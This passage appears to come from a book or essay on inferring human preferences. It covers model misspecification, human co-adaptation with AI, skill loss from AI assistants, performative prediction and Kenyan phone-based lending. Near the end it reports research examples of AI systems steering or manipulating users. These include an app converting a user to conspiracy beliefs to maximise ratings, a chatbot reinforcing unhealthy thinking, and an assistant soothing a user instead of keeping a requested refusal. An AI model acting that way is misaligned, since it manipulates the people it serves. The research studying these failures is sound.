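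The models in these examples are clearly wrong about people, but small errors can also matter. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a model with a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to a nearly correct reward. They had presumed in 2023 that it would. However small the error in the discount factor, for some rewards the learner infers something almost unrelated to the true reward. The same is true of small errors about what actions lead to.

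Someone with a monthly discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent to lending €100 for a month and getting back €101.01, so they accept this offer half the time. A learner that assumes 0.98 values the repayment at only €98.99. To explain why the person accepts so often, it has to infer that they get €1.01 worth of pleasure from lending itself. An assistant that managed the person's money on this basis would hand over €100 in return for €99.50 on the same day, which the person would refuse. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor is enough to cause this, and researchers' estimates of how people discount the future differ by much more than that.

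Skalse and Abate also showed that opposite rewards can produce behaviour that differs only slightly. A user who picks pizza on 50.1 per cent of evenings and one who picks it on 49.9 per cent are practically impossible to tell apart, yet one prefers pizza and the other salad. Confusing them does little harm if both are nearly indifferent, but a lot if they care strongly and choose carelessly. We can't tell which is the case from their choices, because the choices determine only the product of β and v.

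These proofs concern the worst case over all possible rewards, including very strange ones. Skalse and Abate note that a learner might avoid some of the failures by considering only plausible rewards. The learner would then have to be sure that the true reward is among them.

Even a reward model with a tiny average error can lead to a bad policy, because acting on the model changes how often each case comes up. Suppose a reward model learned from records of 1,000 dinners is exactly right about every dish except one, which the user ordered once and the model overrates by 5 units. Its average error over the records is 0.005. If the mistake makes that dish look like the best one, an assistant that maximises the learned reward will order it every evening, and the error will be 5 every time. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a related problem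 in simulated control tasks. Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the performance of the policy trained alongside it, but the same reward can fail when it is reused to train a new policy from scratch.

For the pizza list, a model's accuracy under the old order is no reason to trust it, since even a model in which the user prefers salad fits perfectly. Accuracy under both orders is much more informative. It rules out the explanations based on taste alone and on position alone, and it is enough for deciding how to arrange the list, because keeping pizza on top is better by 0.08 an evening if the user's salad choices are mistakes, and the order hardly matters if they reflect the user's mood. But even perfect accuracy under both orders doesn't determine whether the assistant should order pizza without asking.

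## How do people change when a robot or an AI assistant adapts to them?

If an assistant puts pizza at the top of the menu for some weeks and then salad, comparing the two periods shows the effect of the menu order only if the user hasn't changed in between. That is a reasonable assumption over a month, but over a year of daily use the user may stop reading the menu, learn what the assistant is good at, or order dishes partly to influence its later suggestions. Researchers call it *co-adaptation* when a person and a machine each change their behaviour in response to the other.

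### Four changes and what each does to the model

In the Boltzmann rule, the probability of choosing option a depends on βV(a). It helps to split the value V(a) into two parts:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) R(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. R(o) is how much the person wants outcome o, and P(o | a) is how likely the person thinks o is after choosing a. That likelihood depends partly on what the machine will do.

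| What changes | Example | What goes wrong in the observation model |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | After months of one-tap orders, the user compares dishes less carefully | β |
| Beliefs about the machine | The user learns that the app usually lists a good dish first | P(o \| a) |
| Strategy | The user orders salad twice so that the app stops suggesting pizza | The assumption that people choose only for this evening's sake |
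| Tastes | The user eats so much pizza that they grow fonder of it | R |

When people's skills, beliefs or strategies change, they act differently even though their reward function R stays the same. A reward learner that doesn't model these changes will wrongly infer that their preferences have changed.

Suppose a user values pizza 0.42 more than salad, and being at the top of an app's list adds another 0.42 to a dish's value. With pizza on top, the user orders it on 70 per cent of evenings. The user then comes to trust the app's ranking, which raises the boost from the top position to 1.50 and pizza orders to 87 per cent of evenings. An assistant that still assumes the old boost will infer that the user's preference for pizza has risen from 0.42 to 1.50. If it then put salad on top, it would expect the user to order pizza on 75 per cent of evenings, but the user would order it on only 25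 per cent. Testing both orders again would reveal the mistake, but an assistant that tested them last year has no obvious reason to repeat the test.

### Helping someone who is still finding out what they like

People may also be learning about their own tastes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help such a person. In a multi-armed bandit, a player faces several slot machines, called arms, with unknown payout rates, and must divide a limited number of pulls between trying new arms and using the best one so far. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or another. The person sees the payout, but the robot sees only the requests. Their shared goal is low *regret*, the reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time.

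The robot can easily help a person who already knows the best arm and only occasionally asks for the wrong one by mistake. It can pull whichever arm the person has requested most often, and Chan and colleagues proved that the total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. In general, a player who has to learn the payout rates cannot achieve this.

The same robot can do lasting harm to a user who is still learning what they like. Suppose a meal at a familiar pizzeria is worth 0.5 to the user, and a meal at a new Thai restaurant is worth 1 on 80 per cent of visits and 0 on the rest. The user's first Thai meal is a bad one, so they go back to pizza and ask for Thai only occasionally. Left alone, they would soon have enough good Thai meals to switch. An assistant that assumes they already know their tastes treats these requests as mistakes and orders pizza,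 so the user never has those meals and loses an average of 0.3 an evening.

A robot that takes into account that a person is still learning what they like can order each dish on a few evenings, spaced further and further apart, and otherwise order the dish the person requests most. Chan and colleagues proved that this eventually leads to the best choice, provided that the person asks most often for the dish that has been best for them so far.

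They also ran simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, averaging results across 100,000 games. They trained a neural network to help one type of simulated person, then paired it with other types. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help. For scale, always pulling the best arm would earn about 40 points per game on average.

| How the person learns | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
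|---|---|---|
| Picks the best arm so far, with some random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that could still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot ignored the person's learning, four of the five people did worse than with no help. Chan and colleagues repeated the test in games where the person and the robot took turns, and in games where the robot moved first or let the person choose. Help that ignored learning was again worse than none in almost every case.

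Knowing that a person is learning doesn't always let a robot help them. The first person in the table gained only from the robot trained on people exactly like them, and lost between 0.11 and 2.20 points with the robots trained on the other learners. Yet the robot trained on people like the first person helped all the other imperfect learners. The easiest person to help was the one who repeats a choice after a win, although that is a poor strategy for someone playing alone. The robot can tell from each of this person's requests whether the last pull paid out, so it can play as if it had seen the payouts itself.

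All of these people were simulated, so the numbers depend on five invented ways of learning. But real users' mistakes while learning also depend on one another. One unlucky meal affects the next choice, and an assistant that acts on that choice can make the mistake permanent.

### Partners who adjust to each other

Experiments with real people and robots have mostly studied changes in people's strategy. In 2016 Stefanos Nikolaidis and three colleagues had people and a robot carry a table through a doorway. Each pair could turn the table in two ways, and people often started with the worse one. The robot estimated each person's *adaptability*, the chance that they would switch to the robot's way after a disagreement.

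Suppose each disagreement loses the team 5 points and switching would eventually gain 40. Someone with an adaptability of 0.5 gives way after two disagreements on average, so the robot should insist. With an adaptability of 0.05, it would take 20 disagreements and lose the team 100 points, so the robot should give way itself. In experiments with 69 people, this approach improved team performance, and people trusted the robot about as much as one trained by an established method in which the partners swap roles. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applied the model to a robot arm that people steer. If the robot sets adaptability to 0, it always helps with the user's own goal, and if it sets it to 1, it always heads for the goal it considers best. A reward learner trained on the behavior of someone who gave way could easily infer that they had preferred the robot's way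 all along.

Also in 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues designed a self-driving car that predicts how a human driver will react to each manoeuvre and plans accordingly. In a driving simulator, it could slow people down by merging in front of them, or get them to cross a junction first by backing up slightly. Its fitted model of human driving worked for people meeting the car for the first time.

Self-driving cars that plan how to influence human drivers worked less well on people who kept meeting them. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) reports a test of such cars. Online participants, who chose whether to yield or pass, passed more often by the end. In a simulator, where the car tried to slow people down, drivers got further along the road in their last encounter than in their first. The average gain was large, at about 1.1 times the standard deviation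 of the individual changes. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes a version with 12 in-person drivers who first practised without the self-driving cars until they were reliably expert, so the gain was probably not just better driving. Online participants had learned to ignore the car, while those in the simulator anticipated it and kept out of its way.

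These drivers presumably still wanted to get ahead without crashing. The change in their strategy and their beliefs about the car was enough to make a model of their first reactions wrong after a modest number of encounters.

Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019) studied the opposite mistake, training a machine as if people played the way it does. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and deliver soups. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with people, whose habits they had not encountered in training. Carroll's team then recorded pairs of people playing, trained a network to imitate them, and trained a new agent alongside the imitation. This agent generally did better with real people than the self-trained ones. The imitation was only approximate, because it had a fixed way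 of playing, while real players learned during a game to anticipate their partner's habits. So a fixed model of people can be much better than none, even when those people adapt.

### The same person in three different games

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, isolated strategy by fixing what people wanted. Each participant controlled one number, h, with a mouse or touchscreen and watched a bar whose height was their cost. Their only instruction was to make the bar as small as possible. The bar also depended on a number m that a machine controlled and they couldn't see. The machine was minimising a cost of its own:

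machine's cost = ½m² − hm + h²

To see how the machine's behaviour matters, suppose the person's cost is (h − 1)² + (m − 2)², an invented formula that is simpler than the real one. The person's cost is lowest when h is 1 and m is 2, while the machine's is lowest when both are 0. For any given h, the machine minimises its cost by setting m equal to h.

| How the machine behaves | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
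|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts so slowly that the person treats m as fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Matches h at once | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| Always sets m to −h/2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The first row is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own number. In the second, the person discovers that raising h also raises m, and exploits this. In the third, every move the person makes towards h = 1 pushes m further from 2. The two effects cancel at h = 0, so the person stays there because it is the best the machine's rule allows, even though the result is the worst in the table.

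Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with a different group of 20 people. In the first, the machine adjusted m at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, people's choices matched the Nash prediction, but at the fastest they moved to the outcome in which the person leads. In the second, the machine varied its rule slightly to estimate how people responded and then adjusted to that estimate, and the result moved further in the person's favour. In the third, it tried small changes to the slope of its rule and moved the slope in whichever direction lowered its own cost, without estimating what people wanted. By the end, its cost was statistically indistinguishable from the lowest possible, and people were worse off.

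Their cost functions stayed the same throughout, but their choices depended on how the machine adapted. In the toy version, a reward learner trained only on the last row, without accounting for the machine's rule, would infer that the person wants h to be 0. Each session was short, so the experiment can't show whether people would work out what the machine was doing over weeks, as the drivers did with the cars.

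*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* shows that an inferred preference can change when only effort changes. Ten people did a tracking task with a machine that continually estimated how much weight each gave to accuracy. The estimate rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds when they were instructed on screen to be active, and quickly fell to almost nothing when they were instructed to be passive.

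### What AI assistants do to skill

For AI chatbots, the best evidence of changes in users concerns skill. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Compared with ordinary classroom practice, an unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, and an AI tutor that guided students instead of supplying answers raised them by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without a chatbot, while the guided tutor did not lower exam scores. A model that predicted exam results from practice scores would have wrongly ranked the unrestricted chatbot above ordinary lessons.

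Adults can lose out in the same way when learning something new. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 developers completed two short tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where the study originated, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67, and the AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. Among those with the assistant, the patterns of use that involved asking for explanations or concepts had average scores between 65 and 86 per cent, while those that relied on it to write or fix code averaged between 24 and 39. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so these differences may partly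 reflect who was keener to learn.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three trials with 1,222 people in all for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Participants worked on problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave participants three more problems, which they could skip without penalty.

| Final problems, without AI | Solved, had used AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, had used AI | Skipped, never had AI |
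|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second trial gives the most trustworthy figure for fractions. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few early problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying answers. The second instead used a test taken before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In that trial, 61 per cent of the AI group mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI.

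An observation model could easily lead a learner to misinterpret such a decline. If the model treats a right answer as the better of two options, the drop from 77 to 71 per cent is a fall of about a quarter in β, and the drop in reading from 89 to 76 per cent is a fall of almost a half. A learner that holds β fixed will instead infer that right answers now matter less to these people. An error in β that was the same across all tasks would be harmless, but here β would fall mainly on tasks where people had relied on the assistant. The learner would therefore infer that they care less about those tasks, and might take over more of them.

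The assistant's own records can't correct the mistake, because they only show what people produced with its help. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), performance with AI overestimated people's later speed without it by an average of 0.22 correct items a minute. For comparison, people who had never asked for help solved 3.86 a minute. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that large-scale usage data show people using expertise they already have, but not whether they are becoming more capable, and proposes linking those data to tests that people take alone.

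### Which changes last?

The drivers and the table-carriers changed quickly, and there is no reason to expect them to change back if they keep meeting the machine. A model of how people react to a machine they have never used therefore needs checking soon after deployment. Some strategies learned from a machine can also outlast contact with it. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, one generation of players learned from machine players, and later generations learned from the people before them. In the generation taught by machines, the odds that a move matched the machines' play were about three times as high as in all-human groups. Three generations later, the odds were still nearly twice as high.

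There is much less evidence on lasting loss of skill. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of AI use, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts an hour. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews the trials and concludes that they don't by themselves establish durable loss. One of the studies it covers found benefits during assistance and no later decline. Another tested people on new items straight after they used AI, and their accuracy fell over several weeks.

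Often a person's own skill hardly changes, and the gain disappears when the tool is taken away. *The skill was in the tool, not the person* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in which ChatGPT and some training made 487 management consultants better at data science tasks outside their expertise. Tests without the tool showed no sign that the skill had transferred. Shen and Tamkin cite a similar result for writing, where AI improved people's posts, emails and performance reviews but not what they later wrote alone. For these users, a model of unaided ability fitted before deployment would still be accurate, but a forecast of their work would have to specify whether they had the tool.

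Experienced doctors may become worse at working without AI after they start using it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. A hospital that used the old figure to plan for an AI outage would overestimate its doctors' detection rate by about a quarter. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of physicians in an American survey worry about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but that figure doesn't show whether they have lost any.

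The evidence is weakest for lasting changes in what people want. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant's slant appeared in its users' posts and in their answers to a survey of their own views. They took the survey straight after writing, so it can't show how long the shift lasted, and they may have found a new argument convincing without changing what they value. None of these trials could separate changed tastes from changed beliefs, for the same reason that the Haifa day-care study couldn't.

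### Developers who would not go back

A trial can measure how an AI assistant changes people only if some of them agree to work without it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, could still find such people in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. A virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI. Months of using a tool evidently don't guarantee accurate beliefs about it, so an observation model can't assume that people choose a tool because it works better.

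By the time METR repeated the trial, starting in August 2025, the tools had improved and developers thought more highly of them. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial were 18 per cent faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4 per cent faster, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The researchers don't trust either figure, because people who disliked working without AI avoided the experiment. Some wouldn't join, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

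In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to two hours each, so it saves 32 per cent of the total time. If the developer keeps two of those four out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 20 per cent. If they keep out all four, it falls to zero. The trial still assigns tasks at random, but only from those the developer is willing to risk doing without AI.

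Asking people avoids this problem but brings back the one from the first trial. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot with a different design, in which everyone does the same task and the researchers randomly assign the AI model. Participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Participants could not hold back a task, and none had to work without AI. The trial therefore measures the gain from one model to the next and has no data on how people work unaided.

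## Is it enough to retrain as people respond, or must the response be modelled?

A company whose users change their behaviour in response to its software can refit its model to recent data every month, as the forecasters Lucas criticised kept adjusting their equations. But the refitted model also affects what people do, so next month's data will change again. Retraining may converge or cycle, and the model it converges to may be poor.

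In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart described one way that using a model can make it less accurate. *Goodhart's law* is usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that uses the number of books in a home to predict how well a child will do at school. If university places depend on the prediction, families can buy more books, and the number of books becomes a worse predictor. People can also make a prediction wrong without trying to. When a navigation app recommends the fastest route away from a concert, enough drivers may take it to cause a jam.

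### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of some group would default at the bank's lowest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.2 points to actual defaults. The bank predicts 10 per cent and sees 12. It retrains, predicts 12 and sees 12.4, then predicts 12.4 and sees 12.48. The prediction and the outcome soon settle at 12.5, where they agree and further retraining changes nothing.

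After people respond to a deployed model with parameters θ, the data come from a distribution D(θ). Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same whichever model is in use. If D does depend on θ, "the best model" can mean two things. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data produced by deploying the first, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce.

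Retraining is certain to reach a stable point if people's response is weak enough compared with the shape of the loss. The condition is

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift, on average, for each unit of change in θ. The loss must curve upwards around its best θ, by at least γ. β is the most that a unit shift in the data can change the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For half the squared error, the loss in the next few examples, β and γ are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1. The bank's ε is 0.2, so the distance of its prediction from 12.5 shrinks to a fifth each round. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points of defaults, the bank's predictions would rise from 10 to 22, 36, 54 and eventually 100 per cent.

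Economists worried about this long before machine learning. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in a survey, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would always invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that he was wrong in principle. If the forecast is plotted on the horizontal axis of a square and the outcome it causes on the vertical axis, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where the outcome matches the published forecast.

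### A stable model can be a bad one

Suppose a clinic's app announces a waiting time of θ minutes. The true average is 10 whatever the app announces. But when the forecast is longer, more patients wander off and return out of turn, which scatters the waits more widely around the same average. Let their standard deviation be 0.5θ. The expected loss is then

½[(10 − θ)² + (0.5θ)²]

The clinic retrains by choosing the forecast that best fits its recorded waits. These always average 10, so the forecast settles at 10 after one round.

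| Forecast | Standard deviation of waits | Loss on waits recorded under a forecast of 10 | Loss on the waits it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 14.5 | 10 |
| 6 | 3 | 20.5 | 12.5 |

The optimal forecast is 8, with a loss of 10, but the records collected under a forecast of 10 make 8 look worse, and more records of the same kind wouldn't change that. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

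Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if people respond weakly and the loss isn't too sensitive to the data. But that guarantee can be too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a case where retraining converges to the worst model available. For example, a bus company might run θ buses and face demand of z = 0.75θ busloads, because people give up on an infrequent service. Its net gain is θz − ½θ², so for any given demand the best number of buses is z. Starting from 10 buses, it sees demand of 7.5 and cuts the service to match, then sees 5.6 and cuts again. After ten rounds almost nothing is left. Keeping 10 buses would have yielded a gain of 25 each round, while running none yields zero. The condition for convergence holds here, since ε is 0.75.

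Miller and colleagues propose estimating how the data respond to the model, then choosing the model that does best given that response. The clinic could try forecasts of 10 and 6 for a while, find standard deviations of 5 and 3, infer that the standard deviation is half the forecast, and calculate that 8 is best. It doesn't need to try 8, but it needs to vary the forecast deliberately.

### Responses that jump

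The convergence condition requires that a small change in the model cause only a small change in the data. Decisions with a cut-off break this requirement. For example, many American schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, so a tiny change in a prediction can change whether a student gets help.

Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example in which no stable model exists, and a traffic app can illustrate it. If the app puts the probability of a jam on a bridge above one half, drivers avoid the bridge and it stays clear. Otherwise they all use it and it jams. If the app retrains each day only on the previous day's outcome, a forecast of 0 is followed by a jam, the next day's forecast of 1 is followed by a clear bridge, and the cycle repeats forever, with the forecast completely wrong every day.

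If the app retrains on all the days so far, its forecasts after the same two bad days run 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching one half, while the bridge jams on alternate days. Its average squared error falls from 1 towards 0.25, and by then no single forecast repeated every day would have done noticeably better over the same period.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that this works in general. An algorithm has *no regret* if, over time, its average loss becomes no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If any such algorithm runs for long enough, a random mixture of the models it has deployed is stable however people respond, even if their response jumps. Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues showed, also in 2026, why the randomness is useful. When people respond too strongly for the old condition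 to hold, finding a single stable model belongs to a class of problems with no known fast method, even if the response is smooth and the loss is well behaved.

This removes most of the worry that retraining must run out of control, but where it ends up is still a concern. The mixture is stable but not optimal, and at the clinic the same methods would still settle on 10. A bank using a mixture might also give the same applicant different scores on different days, which a regulator may not accept.

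### Paying people to look rich

The best evidence on whether it helps to model people's responses comes from Kenya, where lenders use phone records to decide who gets a small loan. In 2018, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers have a reason to learn which phone habits improve their chances of approval. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

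Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built a phone app to imitate these lenders and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi. Every week the app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them. In some weeks the payment didn't depend on what they did, and in others it depended on one randomly chosen behaviour, at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.

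These random payments were there to measure how costly each behaviour is to change. The researchers assumed that someone who naturally does x₀ of something, and who receives β cents for each extra unit, picks the x that maximises

βx − ½c(x − x₀)²

The second term is the difficulty of departing from habit, and the best choice is x = x₀ + β/c. The researchers multiplied β/c by a number representing each person's ability to change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found changing twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

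The differences matter more than the average change. If everybody sent 20 more texts, a lender could subtract 20 and lose nothing. When some people send 40 more and others none, the number of texts stops distinguishing rich from poor. A rule that anticipates this gives less weight to whatever is easy to change. (If the people who find it easy are also the people the lender is looking for, the change itself is informative, and the weight should go up.)

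The table shows the rules for predicting income. The standard rule uses LASSO, which picks a few good predictors and does not account for incentives.

| Behaviour | Extra actions a week per cent offered | Weight in standard rule (cents) | Weight in robust rule (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 27 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 18 | 0 | −0.121 |
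| Calls made | 2 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a high income, were intelligent, or belonged to some other type. They randomly assigned each participant a standard or a robust rule, and either hid the formula or disclosed it along with a calculator for trying out different behaviour. The next table gives the typical gap, in dollars, between what the app paid and what it should have paid, across all types.

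| | Standard rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| On behaviour recorded without rewards | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Forecast for a disclosed formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Anyone choosing by fit to past behaviour would have picked the standard rules, which then did worse in use. Disclosing the formula raised their error by 23 per cent. Switching to robust rules at the same time limited the rise to 9.3 per cent. Both figures start from the error of the hidden standard rules. Compared with their own error when hidden, the robust rules lost 11 per cent. (The 2023 revision of an earlier version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018), put these three losses at 17 per cent, less than 8 per cent and 6 per cent.)

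The advantage under disclosure is statistically significant for all types combined, but not for income alone. It may also be larger than a lender should expect. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), the researchers preferred to test types for which the two rules differed noticeably, and these are probably the ones most open to gaming. The model of behaviour forecast an error of 7.78 for the standard rules, far above the actual 4.64, but it still ranked the rules correctly. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that rules can do well without precise cost estimates, as long as they avoid the behaviours most prone to gaming.

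They did not test retraining on real people, but they simulated it with the costs they had measured. After about four rounds, retraining nearly matched the robust rules. Then it got worse, and for predicting intelligence it ended up less accurate than never retraining. In a simpler simulation with invented costs, retraining never settled. The rule put a heavy weight on an easily changed behaviour, people changed it, and the next rule dropped it. People then had no reason to keep changing the behaviour, so it became informative again and the following rule brought it back. Each rule had a squared error below 2 on its training data, but once in use, the errors alternated between about 4,200 and 1,500, while the robust rule's was 7.

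A model of the response has assumptions of its own. The Kenyan estimates would go out of date if the price of a text changed, so the costs c are structural for a change of formula but not for a change of phone tariff. It may also be impossible to estimate the response from ordinary records. If a bank's interest rate is always the same smooth function of an applicant's details, the effect of the rate may be impossible to separate from the effect of the details. Varying the rate a little at random solves the problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report, from work by Licong Lin and Tijana Zrnic, that even a crude model can be worth having when data are scarce. With a model of the response, four times the data roughly halves the part of the error that comes from having a limited sample. Without one, halving the error when searching for the best rule with nine parameters can take more than a thousand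 times the data.

### Learning and steering

The clinic's best forecast is false. Patients wait 10 minutes on average, and the app does better by announcing 8 because patients who expect a short wait stay in their seats. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a change of model into two parts. If φ is the current model and θ the new one,

loss of θ on D(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)]

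Improving the first term is *learning*, or fitting the world as it is, while improving the bracket is *steering*, or moving people to where they are easier to predict. When the clinic goes from 10 to 8, the first term worsens from 12.5 to 14.5 and steering takes off 4.5, so all of the gain comes from changing the patients.

A serious objection to modelling people's responses is that a company can use the results to influence them. The researchers in Nairobi used their estimates to avoid relying on behaviour that people could easily change, but the same estimates show what a company could most easily get people to do. A lender that earned money from text messages, for example, could use them to get borrowers to send more.

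How far a company can steer people depends on its market position. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure this with *performative power*, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause through any action available to it. In a simple theoretical market, a monopoly has the most power, personalised predictions increase a firm's power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes have none. A firm without this power can learn from people's data but can't steer people. Real services are rarely perfect substitutes, though, and an assistant that has spent a year learning someone's habits is hard to replace.

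### When the system can change what people want

The participants in Nairobi presumably wanted the money throughout and changed only how they tried to get it. A system that works with someone for months may also change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with *dynamic-reward Markov decision processes*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a machine acts step by step, and each action leads to a new state and earns a reward from a fixed reward function. In the dynamic version, an action can also change the person's state of mind, and each state of mind has its own reward function. The same action can then be good under one reward function and bad under another, so somebody has to decide which one to use.

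Their main example is Bob, whose app can show him conspiracy videos or leave him alone. Bob as he is now would rate each video at −100 and being left alone at 0. A single video turns him into a believer, who rates each further video at +100. If the app then leaves him alone, he goes back to his old views.

Suppose the app is scored by what Bob wants at each moment. Over ten days of videos, converting him scores −100 once and +100 nine times, a total of 800, so the app converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time.

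Judging everything by Bob's initial views protects him here, because ten videos would then score −1,000. But if Bob is a believer when the app learns his preferences, it will keep showing him videos forever, although he would have lost interest if left alone. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's unhealthy ways of thinking and keeps encouraging them when he would otherwise have come to question them. Serving initial wishes doesn't rule out influence either. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that served this ambition would push him into a life he would hate once he had it.

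Optimizing for people's final views is no safer. For example, Alice might ask her assistant to refuse her any unhealthy food. If the assistant is optimized for her final satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may be easier than continuing to refuse, and she would end up sincerely satisfied.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives. Each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that, in many situations, it allows only inaction. The numbers alone aren't enough to determine which influence is welcome, since many people would approve of the same plan if the videos were piano lessons, which a child dislikes at first and later loves.

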